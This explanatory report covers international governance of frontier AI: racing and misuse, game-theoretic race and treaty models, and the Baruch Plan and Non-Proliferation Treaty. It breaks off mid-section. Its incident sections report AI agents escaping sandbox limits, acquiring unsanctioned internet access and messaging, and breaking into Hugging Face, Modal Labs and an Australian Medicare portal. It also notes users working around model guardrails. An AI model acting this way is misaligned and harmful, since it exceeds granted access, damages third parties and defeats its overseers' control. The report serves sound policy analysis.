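# Global institutions for governing frontier and dual-use AI, and whether including more countries reduces racing

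## Racing, misuse and the case for rules across borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models. The same model can draft a contract, search software for flaws and help a chemist plan an experiment, so the technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. International governance of frontier AI covers the treaties, agencies, forums and bargains through which states try to manage these models jointly. Some of these already operate, and others have not been put into practice. They range from bodies open to every country to policies that depend on one country staying ahead of the rest. Their advocates disagree most about whether including more countries, or giving them more, makes the technology safer.

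Racing and misuse are the two dangers that drive most of the proposals. Racing is competition in which each developer or state cuts safety effort or speeds up for fear that a rival will get there first. Much competition falls outside that definition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, contrasts a "race to the bottom" with a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the safer one.

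Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude while writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but let some through. When a guided rocket failed its test, the group asked Claude why. They never got the weapons to work. As is typical of misuse, the developer is in one country, the user is in a second, and the likely victims may live in a third.

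Models can also fail and cause harm that nobody intended, which is different from misuse. Racing makes such failures more likely if hurried developers skimp on safeguards. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 were such failures.

### Two incidents in 2026

Both involved AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI later said the trouble came mainly from an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. The company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents, but the agents found ways to get both. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* cites a review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, which found that some 1,200 agents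 exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, whose site hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. One agent had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and another used them to run code on several of the company's servers.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. The agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own technical account, reports that the company missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

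The other incident happened earlier but became public later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. It also saw unpublished aggregate statistics, though the portal holds no individual patient data, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*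 (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It attributed the delay since August to checking the facts. The agency's own monitoring had missed the break-in, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

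The Medicare case is a better argument for rules across borders than the Hugging Face attack, which ran largely between American companies and within reach of American law. Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, and its government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. But OpenAI, an American company, had decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and it held the records of what the agent did. Australia found out when OpenAI wrote to it. A hotline for AI incidents, such as the one the United States and China have since agreed on, might let the countries it connects find out sooner. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

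### Does racing change what developers do?

Neither incident proves that racing was the cause, because a careless company with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. Better evidence comes from developers who changed a safety practice and gave competition as the reason.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind, in the wording PC Gamer quotes. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework dating from 2023, until Version 3.0 removed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant so far. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Firstpost,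 Anthropic's stated reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which Version 3.4, in force from July, keeps. Although a company has a strong motive to blame its rivals for a promise it no longer wants to keep, a promise that lapses when a rival is close fits the definition of racing almost exactly.

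On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. They wanted the means to slow down later if that became necessary. The count passed 1,200 within a day, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would prefer that all hold back but none will hold back alone. Signing a letter takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence than the changed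 policy.

Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown outright. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, he argued, and a more capable swarm as badly misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits outside evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
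2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

An Anthropic co-founder believes an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But he says the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

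Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November, quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, proposes a rule for all frontier companies. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a significantly more capable model appears, nobody may use it to improve future models. Anthropic on its own will wait 14 days. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would delay progress by 84 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a very rough idea of how much less cautious a company is when its rivals aren't bound by the same rule. It is only very rough because Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment and a first small step.

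OpenAI, however, paused training twice in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, resuming on 1 October after it had tightened security. Neither pause resulted from a treaty or a rival's promise. A company can therefore hold back on its own despite competition, at least for a few weeks and after a public embarrassment. The pauses are little evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year before anything had gone wrong.

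### Why one country's rules fall short

Nearly all of this evidence concerns American companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a frontier dominated by two American companies, with China far behind. If that is right, Congress could end much of the race through domestic law, without an international agreement. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines such a law, with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits.

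The disagreement is about how long the American lead will last and how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first, but he thinks there is room for a measured slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes. If Lifland overestimates the years required, American rules alone could contain racing for a while. Australian rules could not, because Australia can punish harm on its own territory but cannot slow the training of a model in California.

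National rules are even weaker against misuse. A government can license a company's products, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its police also cannot reach users abroad, even when the product is domestic.

The two governments that matter most reacted badly to Amodei's September proposal. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto quotes both reactions.

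### What inclusion can mean

The Global Times made two complaints together, but they need different remedies. A country outside the leading group can gain any of three things from an arrangement.

- **A seat and a vote.** The country helps to write the rules and to judge whether others keep them. This spreads no dangerous technology. It also does nothing by itself to make a country stop racing.
- **A share of the benefits.** The country receives revenue, training for its people, computing time or the use of AI services, often in return for accepting rules. The supplier keeps control and can withdraw the benefit if the country breaks its word.
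- **Access to the capability itself.** The country holds a frontier model's parameters, or owns the means to train one, and nobody else can switch it off. This answers the fear of falling behind most directly, and it also adds to the number of places from which misuse or a failure can start.

Amodei wants to talk to Beijing about safety while denying it chips, so his plan would include China to some extent in the first sense and exclude it in the third. An argument that "inclusion" reduces racing is therefore incomplete unless the sense, of the three, is specified.

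### Reduction or displacement

Displacement occurs when racing or misuse moves to another country, programme, technical input or actor without falling in total. An agreement can look successful to its members despite displacement, because they usually measure only what they regulate. Displacement has four main routes.

| Route | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| To states outside the rules | Developers move, or rivals in non-member states take up the work | Data-centre building and model releases in those states speed up after the rules begin |
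| To secret or military programmes | Work continues where inspectors do not go | Chips, electricity and specialist staff that declared projects cannot account for |
| From a controlled input to an uncontrolled one | Users or developers switch to a substitute | Use of the controlled input falls while capability, or harm, keeps rising |
| From states to companies | Governments keep their promises while private developers race on | Companies' testing times and safety commitments stay as they were, or shrink |

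Hugging Face's own investigation is a small, harmless example of substitution. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company's analysts wanted AI help with more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents, but the safety guardrails of commercial frontier models got in the way. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. An attacker who meets a refusal can make the same switch. If the substitute is weaker, part of the danger goes away and the rest moves to the new model.

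The Medicare agent and the main model in the Hugging Face attack were both internal to OpenAI, so rules that applied only to models on sale would have covered neither. Under such rules, a developer could do its riskiest work in a hidden programme before release.

Showing that an arrangement caused a reduction requires figures for members and outsiders from before and after the rules took effect, and some estimate of what the outsiders would have done without them. Incident counts are unreliable evidence because they depend partly on how hard people look. The Medicare break-in came to light because OpenAI searched its old runs, so a treaty that obliged every developer to search would at first make the world look more dangerous. A fall in reports could mean either that there were fewer incidents or that people had stopped looking.

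Racing is easier to observe, since it consists of choices about time and effort. If a common rule took effect, an observer could check whether companies waited 60 days where they had waited 14, whether they restored promises to pause even with a rival close behind, and whether developers outside the rule sped up meanwhile. These checks depend on verification, the means by which parties establish that others are keeping an agreement, and access for it is already contentious. Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. When METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October, OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

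## What models predict when rivals share benefits or join a treaty

No treaty yet limits how fast anyone develops frontier AI, so nobody can measure how such a limit would affect racing. Most claims about inclusion rest instead on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The models are crude, and some contradict each other. But building one requires stating what each rival wants and knows, and the contradictions mostly come from differences in those assumptions.

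### A leader and a close second

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers extend. In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, a disaster hits every team.

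A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

Now suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The second team's options determine how careful the leader can be:

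1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D.
2. Overtaking is then worth s − D to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's safe win multiplied by the chance that the win is safe.
4. The second team is indifferent when s − D = (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s = D/e.

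If the leader went above D/e, the second team would cut corners and overtake it. The leader therefore stops at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but explain it in one sentence, without the steps above.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times in four. If enmity falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, safety rises to 0.8. The leader can take more precautions because the second team has less to gain by overtaking.

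Adding teams, by contrast, lowers expected safety. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then n random draws divide that interval into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(n + 1). The leader's lead over the second team is one of these pieces. At e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so expected safety falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five.

### Sharing benefits and sharing capability

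The formula depends only on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so proposals to include more countries can be judged by how they change that ratio. Sharing benefits lowers enmity because it makes a rival's win less bad. Sharing capability adds teams and narrows the lead. A bargain that halved both enmity and the lead would leave safety unchanged.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, merging projects, agreeing on common aims, and sharing technologies or discoveries. In their model, however, sharing technologies can also shrink the lead.

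We can extend the arithmetic to a pure transfer of benefits. We again assume a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, but both teams now promise that the winner will give the loser a third of the prize. We also assume that each unit is worth as much to the receiver as to the giver. The winner then gets 0.67, and the loser gets 0.53 instead of 0.2. Losing is now worth four-fifths as much as winning, so effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader can choose complete safety. Even after the transfer, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

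*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study a windfall clause, a developer's advance promise to share extraordinary profits from AI. In the model, lower enmity raises a team's average payoff because it makes the win more likely to be safe and makes losing less painful. For two teams that can see each other, with capabilities between 0 and 0.5, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles expected safety and triples each team's average payoff.

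All of this assumes that both sides believe the promise to share benefits, and the winner of a race for overwhelming power would have little reason to keep it. Much also depends on the source of the enmity. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) trace enmity either to an existing rivalry or to a technology so powerful that losing the race would damage a state's security. They expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners when racing to build a new fighter jet, because losing that race changes little. Shared revenue can make up for lost sales, but it offers much less to a government that expects the winner to dictate terms to it.

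### What rivals know about each other

Treaties usually require members to disclose things, and Armstrong and colleagues found that disclosure can backfire. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for a race between two teams:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 78% |
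| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both columns when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger comes when both teams are weak. If each team also knows the other's capability, the danger comes when the two are close, however capable they are. When capabilities vary widely and enmity is high, close contests cause more disasters than pairs of weak teams do, so it is safer for teams to know only their own capability. When enmity is lower and capabilities vary less, it is safer for them to know each other's as well.

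Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption for a race between two states and add a measure called decisiveness, which sets how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. A net lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, 73% at 10, and more than 99% at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of winning by more. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, openness is safer, partly because states that learn they are far apart compete less.

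The paper illustrates the result with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, spurred the United States on by revealing that the Soviet Union was further along than American officials had thought. President Eisenhower then revived a satellite project he had let drift.

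Four cases, one for each combination of secrecy and gap, can illustrate a model but can't test it. The missile case fits only in part. Mistaken fear doesn't explain why the United States went from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 in the four years after it discovered its mistake, and building many missiles is different from building unsafe ones.

These results are weaker evidence against inspection in AI treaties than they seem, because the states in these models learn each other's capabilities but can't make agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that where agreements are possible, information can help, because each state can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Sharing information is dangerous when rivals learn how close their capabilities are but no agreement binds either of them.

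The basic model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare did so during testing and internal use, before anyone had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve a version in which the loser's precautions count. Safety is lower in that version because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions, but part of the benefit depends on what its rival does. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its capability, each may choose as little as 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered. An arrangement that gave more states their own frontier models to test could therefore add risk even if those states never won.

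### Laggards who might still win

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, widening the leader's lead never increases the danger when capabilities are public. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives a reason to doubt that this holds generally. In its model, states decide whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A less advanced state still has some chance of winning with a cruder version. If enmity is moderate or the less advanced state is weak, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

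If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, however, it gambles on the technology it has. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the former laggard can get the same performance from technology it understands better. This result assumes that knowledge grows over time and makes a given level of performance safer, and that a laggard can win by luck. Armstrong and colleagues make neither assumption. If both assumptions are true of AI, holding a rival back works best when it puts the rival out of contention, and may work worst when it leaves the rival behind, frightened and still able to gamble.

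*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that sharing safety research can increase the risk of disaster. For example, a state might be willing to deploy a weak version of a technology with a 5% risk of disaster, but not a strong version with a 30% risk. If shared research cuts the strong version's risk to 15%, the state may switch to it, tripling the risk it runs. This effect, called risk compensation, disappears when enmity is so high that the state would have deployed the strong version anyway. Any safety improvement is then a gain, so the case for sharing safety techniques with a rival is strongest when relations are worst.

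Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain between a leader and a laggard. The laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the nuclear bargain offered civilian technology to states that renounced weapons. The pact needs no outside enforcer if each side prefers keeping it to losing it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow. Presumably this is because a leader has little to offer a rival that has nearly caught up and little to fear from one far behind.

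### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that self-interest won't stop a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), even if racing could destroy everyone. In the paper's model, the catastrophe hits both players no matter which of them deploys first. Each player therefore counts the same loss whether it moves now or waits. The loss cancels out, so players race as if the risk weren't there, however large it is.

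*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Governments in its model either pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the value of a safe win. Because pausing removes the risk, this harm no longer cancels out when governments compare the two options.

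In a simplified version, a state values a safe win at W, a catastrophe at −C and a mutual pause at 0. If its rival has paused, racing has an expected value of 0.85W − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is more than about 5.7 times W. If the rival is racing regardless, the state races too, because pausing would leave it exposed to the catastrophe with no chance of winning.

The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both players pause and one where both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player would race even if its rival had paused. Where a mutual pause is stable, a treaty needs few punishments, but it must provide enough verification to convince each government that the other has really paused.

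Whether governments are in that position depends on what they believe. If they put the risk at 1%, C has to be 99 times W before a pause is worth keeping. A president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" has set W very high. Evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as any clause in an agreement to whether governments keep it.

### Why most states stay out of a good treaty

The race models offer little insight into how many states would sign a treaty, a problem economists have studied for environmental agreements. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that nobody can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

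In a model with 20 identical states, each can contribute to a common good, for instance by limiting a dangerous activity. A state that contributes gives up 10 units of payoff, and every state, including the contributor, gains 3.

| States contributing | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | no outsiders |

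A coalition of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three would lose by continuing to contribute, so they stop too, and the payoff of the state that left drops from 2 to 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside and would get 5 inside. The other 16 states free-ride, enjoying the benefit without contributing. The 20 states together gain 200, a fifth of the 1,000 they would gain if everyone contributed.

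Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in this kind of game, but "small" can mean fewer than three or 200 or more, depending on the problem. If the benefit in the example drops from 3 to 0.6, the stable coalition grows to 17, but full cooperation is then worth only 2 to each state. Near-universal membership can therefore be a sign that the members had little to gain from cooperating.

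Several changes to the game would lead more states to join, and one is a benefit that only members receive. Each state from the fifth onward loses 7 by joining, so a members-only benefit worth more than 7 would bring everyone in. Access to computing power or advanced models could be such a benefit if outsiders can't get it elsewhere.

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) study treaties that make trade depend on cooperation. They find that this creates at best a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others do. For example, if each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider at no loss to itself, an outsider loses 2 when there are four members, which is too little to make it join. When there are 15 members it loses 7.5, which is enough, so the penalty works only after most states have joined.

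States could also form several small agreements. If the 20 states form five coalitions of four, each coalition is stable for the same reason as before, and all 20 contribute. Some climate policy modellers have found that, without enforcement, several voluntary coalitions can sustain more cooperation than one regime for everyone. Each state would still rather be left out, so the last few coalitions may never form. In laboratory experiments, many people contribute when they see others do so, which the theory does not predict.

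The states in this game are identical, whereas the companies that train frontier AI models are concentrated in two countries. A treaty between those two could cover most of the danger, and the absence of the other 190 or so would do little harm at first. But Barrett's outsiders only enjoy what the members provide, while an outsider in an AI race has more to gain by speeding up once the leaders slow down, because it then has a chance of winning. The longer the leaders hold back, the more states will have that chance.

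### Misuse and the weakest link

Misuse poses a different problem for a treaty, which economists call a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. The standard example is a dyke around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Suppose 19 of 20 states require AI companies to check who is using their most dangerous functions, and the checks stop 90% of malicious users. Companies in the remaining state stop only 10%. An attacker who can choose freely will use a company in that state, so the effort of the other 19 is largely wasted.

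States have less incentive to free-ride here than in Barrett's game. If careful screening costs each state 10, and each gains 30 only if all of them screen, a state that drops out saves 10 but loses 30, so none wants to free-ride. The problem is states that can't screen or see little benefit in it. If one of 20 states would gain only 5 from a secure system, it won't spend 10 on one. The other 19 would each gain 20 after their own costs, so they can easily pool 6 to pay it to screen, which would leave it 1 better off. Sharing benefits this way directly improves safety, and the poorest or most reluctant state may be the best one to pay.

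Misuse resembles a weakest-link problem but isn't exactly one, because attackers can't always switch suppliers and may find the substitute worse. A state with no capable models and no large data centres isn't a weak link for the misuse of frontier models, however weak its laws are. Membership has to cover the places that can supply dangerous capability, and their number grows as the technology gets cheaper. Open-weight models are a harder case, because a single release reaches users even in states with perfect rules.

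There is more historical precedent for wide agreements against the spread of weapons than for agreements that restrain the leading powers. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare ways of governing powerful technologies with military uses. They find a strong precedent for only one multilateral approach, which combines non-proliferation with norms about use. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is discouraging for a treaty on frontier racing, although there have been few such technologies.

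### What treaties have achieved

Most states comply with most treaties, but *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this may show only that negotiators avoided anything difficult. High compliance therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Barrett's pessimism. The paper measures a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States comply easily with a shallow treaty, even without a threat of punishment. A deeper treaty gives them more temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. Even if every state signed and kept an AI agreement, it might still be shallow unless some developer had visibly changed its plans.

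*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of whether treaties work. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, over ten years his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had estimated the effects of treaties quantitatively. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better-quality studies.

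Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties in other fields mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature negotiators control that showed potential to make those other treaties, including security treaties, more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore advise policymakers to use enforcement mechanisms more.

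The pattern fits the theory fairly well. Barrett and Dannenberg observe that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free-riding than cooperation on global public goods, and one likely reason is that a state can withhold market access from a partner that cheats. A shared AI service or supply of computing time could work similarly because the supplier can cut it off, whereas a state that does nothing to make the world safer still benefits when others do.

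The finding on enforcement is still weaker than it sounds, because states accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply. Treaties with penalties might have done better even without the penalties. In the pooled studies, treaties that had an effect tended to work more through socialisation and shared norms than through slow legal processes. That gives some support to forums that cannot punish anyone, provided that participating officials and companies come to regard certain conduct as unacceptable.

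The headline results concern enforcement and don't show whether larger treaties do better than smaller ones. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a protocol for a review of the same type, proposed comparing laws that bind a small group of countries with laws that have almost 200 parties. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because states tend to write shallow rules when they want everyone to sign.

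## Nuclear technology: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is evidence that a treaty can demand a lot of its members and still attract almost every state. All but five of its members have renounced nuclear weapons. Proposals for governing AI often borrow from the NPT for that reason. An earlier attempt, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have applied the same rules to every country, including the United States, then the only one with the bomb, but it was never adopted.

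### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position on atomic energy. Most of the thinking came from five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries run their own nuclear industries and inspectors check that nobody is making weapons. They saw "no prospect of security" in this scheme because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge the owners' intentions.

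*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also run the dangerous plants and release small amounts of material to countries for peaceful purposes. No state could lawfully do the dangerous work itself, so any national enrichment plant would be a violation, and nobody would need to prove what it was for. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that a government that seized those on its soil would gain no great lead.

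The United States stood to lose the most from the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts this because the American monopoly would end anyway and the plan would only end it sooner. President Truman was less realistic and insisted that the Soviets would "never" develop a bomb.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to a new United Nations commission in June 1946. Baruch kept the authority, though he was less firm about outright ownership of mines, and he added penalties. Ordinarily any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Baruch wanted no veto for a state that broke the atomic rules. The order of events was to be:

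1. States agree on the treaty and its penalties.
2. The authority surveys raw materials, sends in inspectors and takes over the dangerous plants.
3. Once the system works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and hands over the rest of its knowledge.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and then settle the details of control.

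Each side asked the other to go first. Under Baruch's sequence, foreigners would map Soviet uranium and factories while the United States kept its bombs and had a large say in when the system was working well enough for it to disarm. An agency with a Western majority would manage part of the Soviet economy, and Moscow would lose the veto, its one sure protection in a body where it was usually outvoted. Gromyko's sequence required the United States to destroy its bombs, its one decisive advantage, in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. A compromise on timing would probably not have been enough, because Stalin already had a crash programme to build a bomb.

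The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions amounted to a refusal, and in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the commission's proposals in the Security Council. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Five months later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

The plan would have included every state in the authority and given each a share of the benefits, but no state could have kept the capability for itself. Its weak point was the transition, which would have left one side exposed and the other not. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue in their paper on the international governance of AI that limits of this kind are easiest to agree before anyone pulls far ahead, because a leader then has less to give up. In 1946 the United States was already far ahead and had a lot to give up.

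### The bargain that replaced it

President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953 was far less ambitious. He proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use the technology for electricity, medicine and farming. Hymans (2011) traces the idea from that speech to the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, and then to Article IV of the NPT. Countries would own their reactors and international officials would inspect them, an arrangement Lilienthal's group had thought hopeless.

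The NPT came into force in 1970 and added a formal exchange:

1. States that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep theirs but may not help others to get them.
2. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection.
3. Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help are supposed to do so.
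4. The nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.
5. Any member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no court and no list of penalties. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over punishing violators.

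Inspection, which the IAEA calls safeguards, rests on bookkeeping. For each plant and each period, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should end with 520 kg. If a physical count finds 514 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so 6 kg is already a concern. In a plant that processes 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals help detect removals that these measurements could miss.

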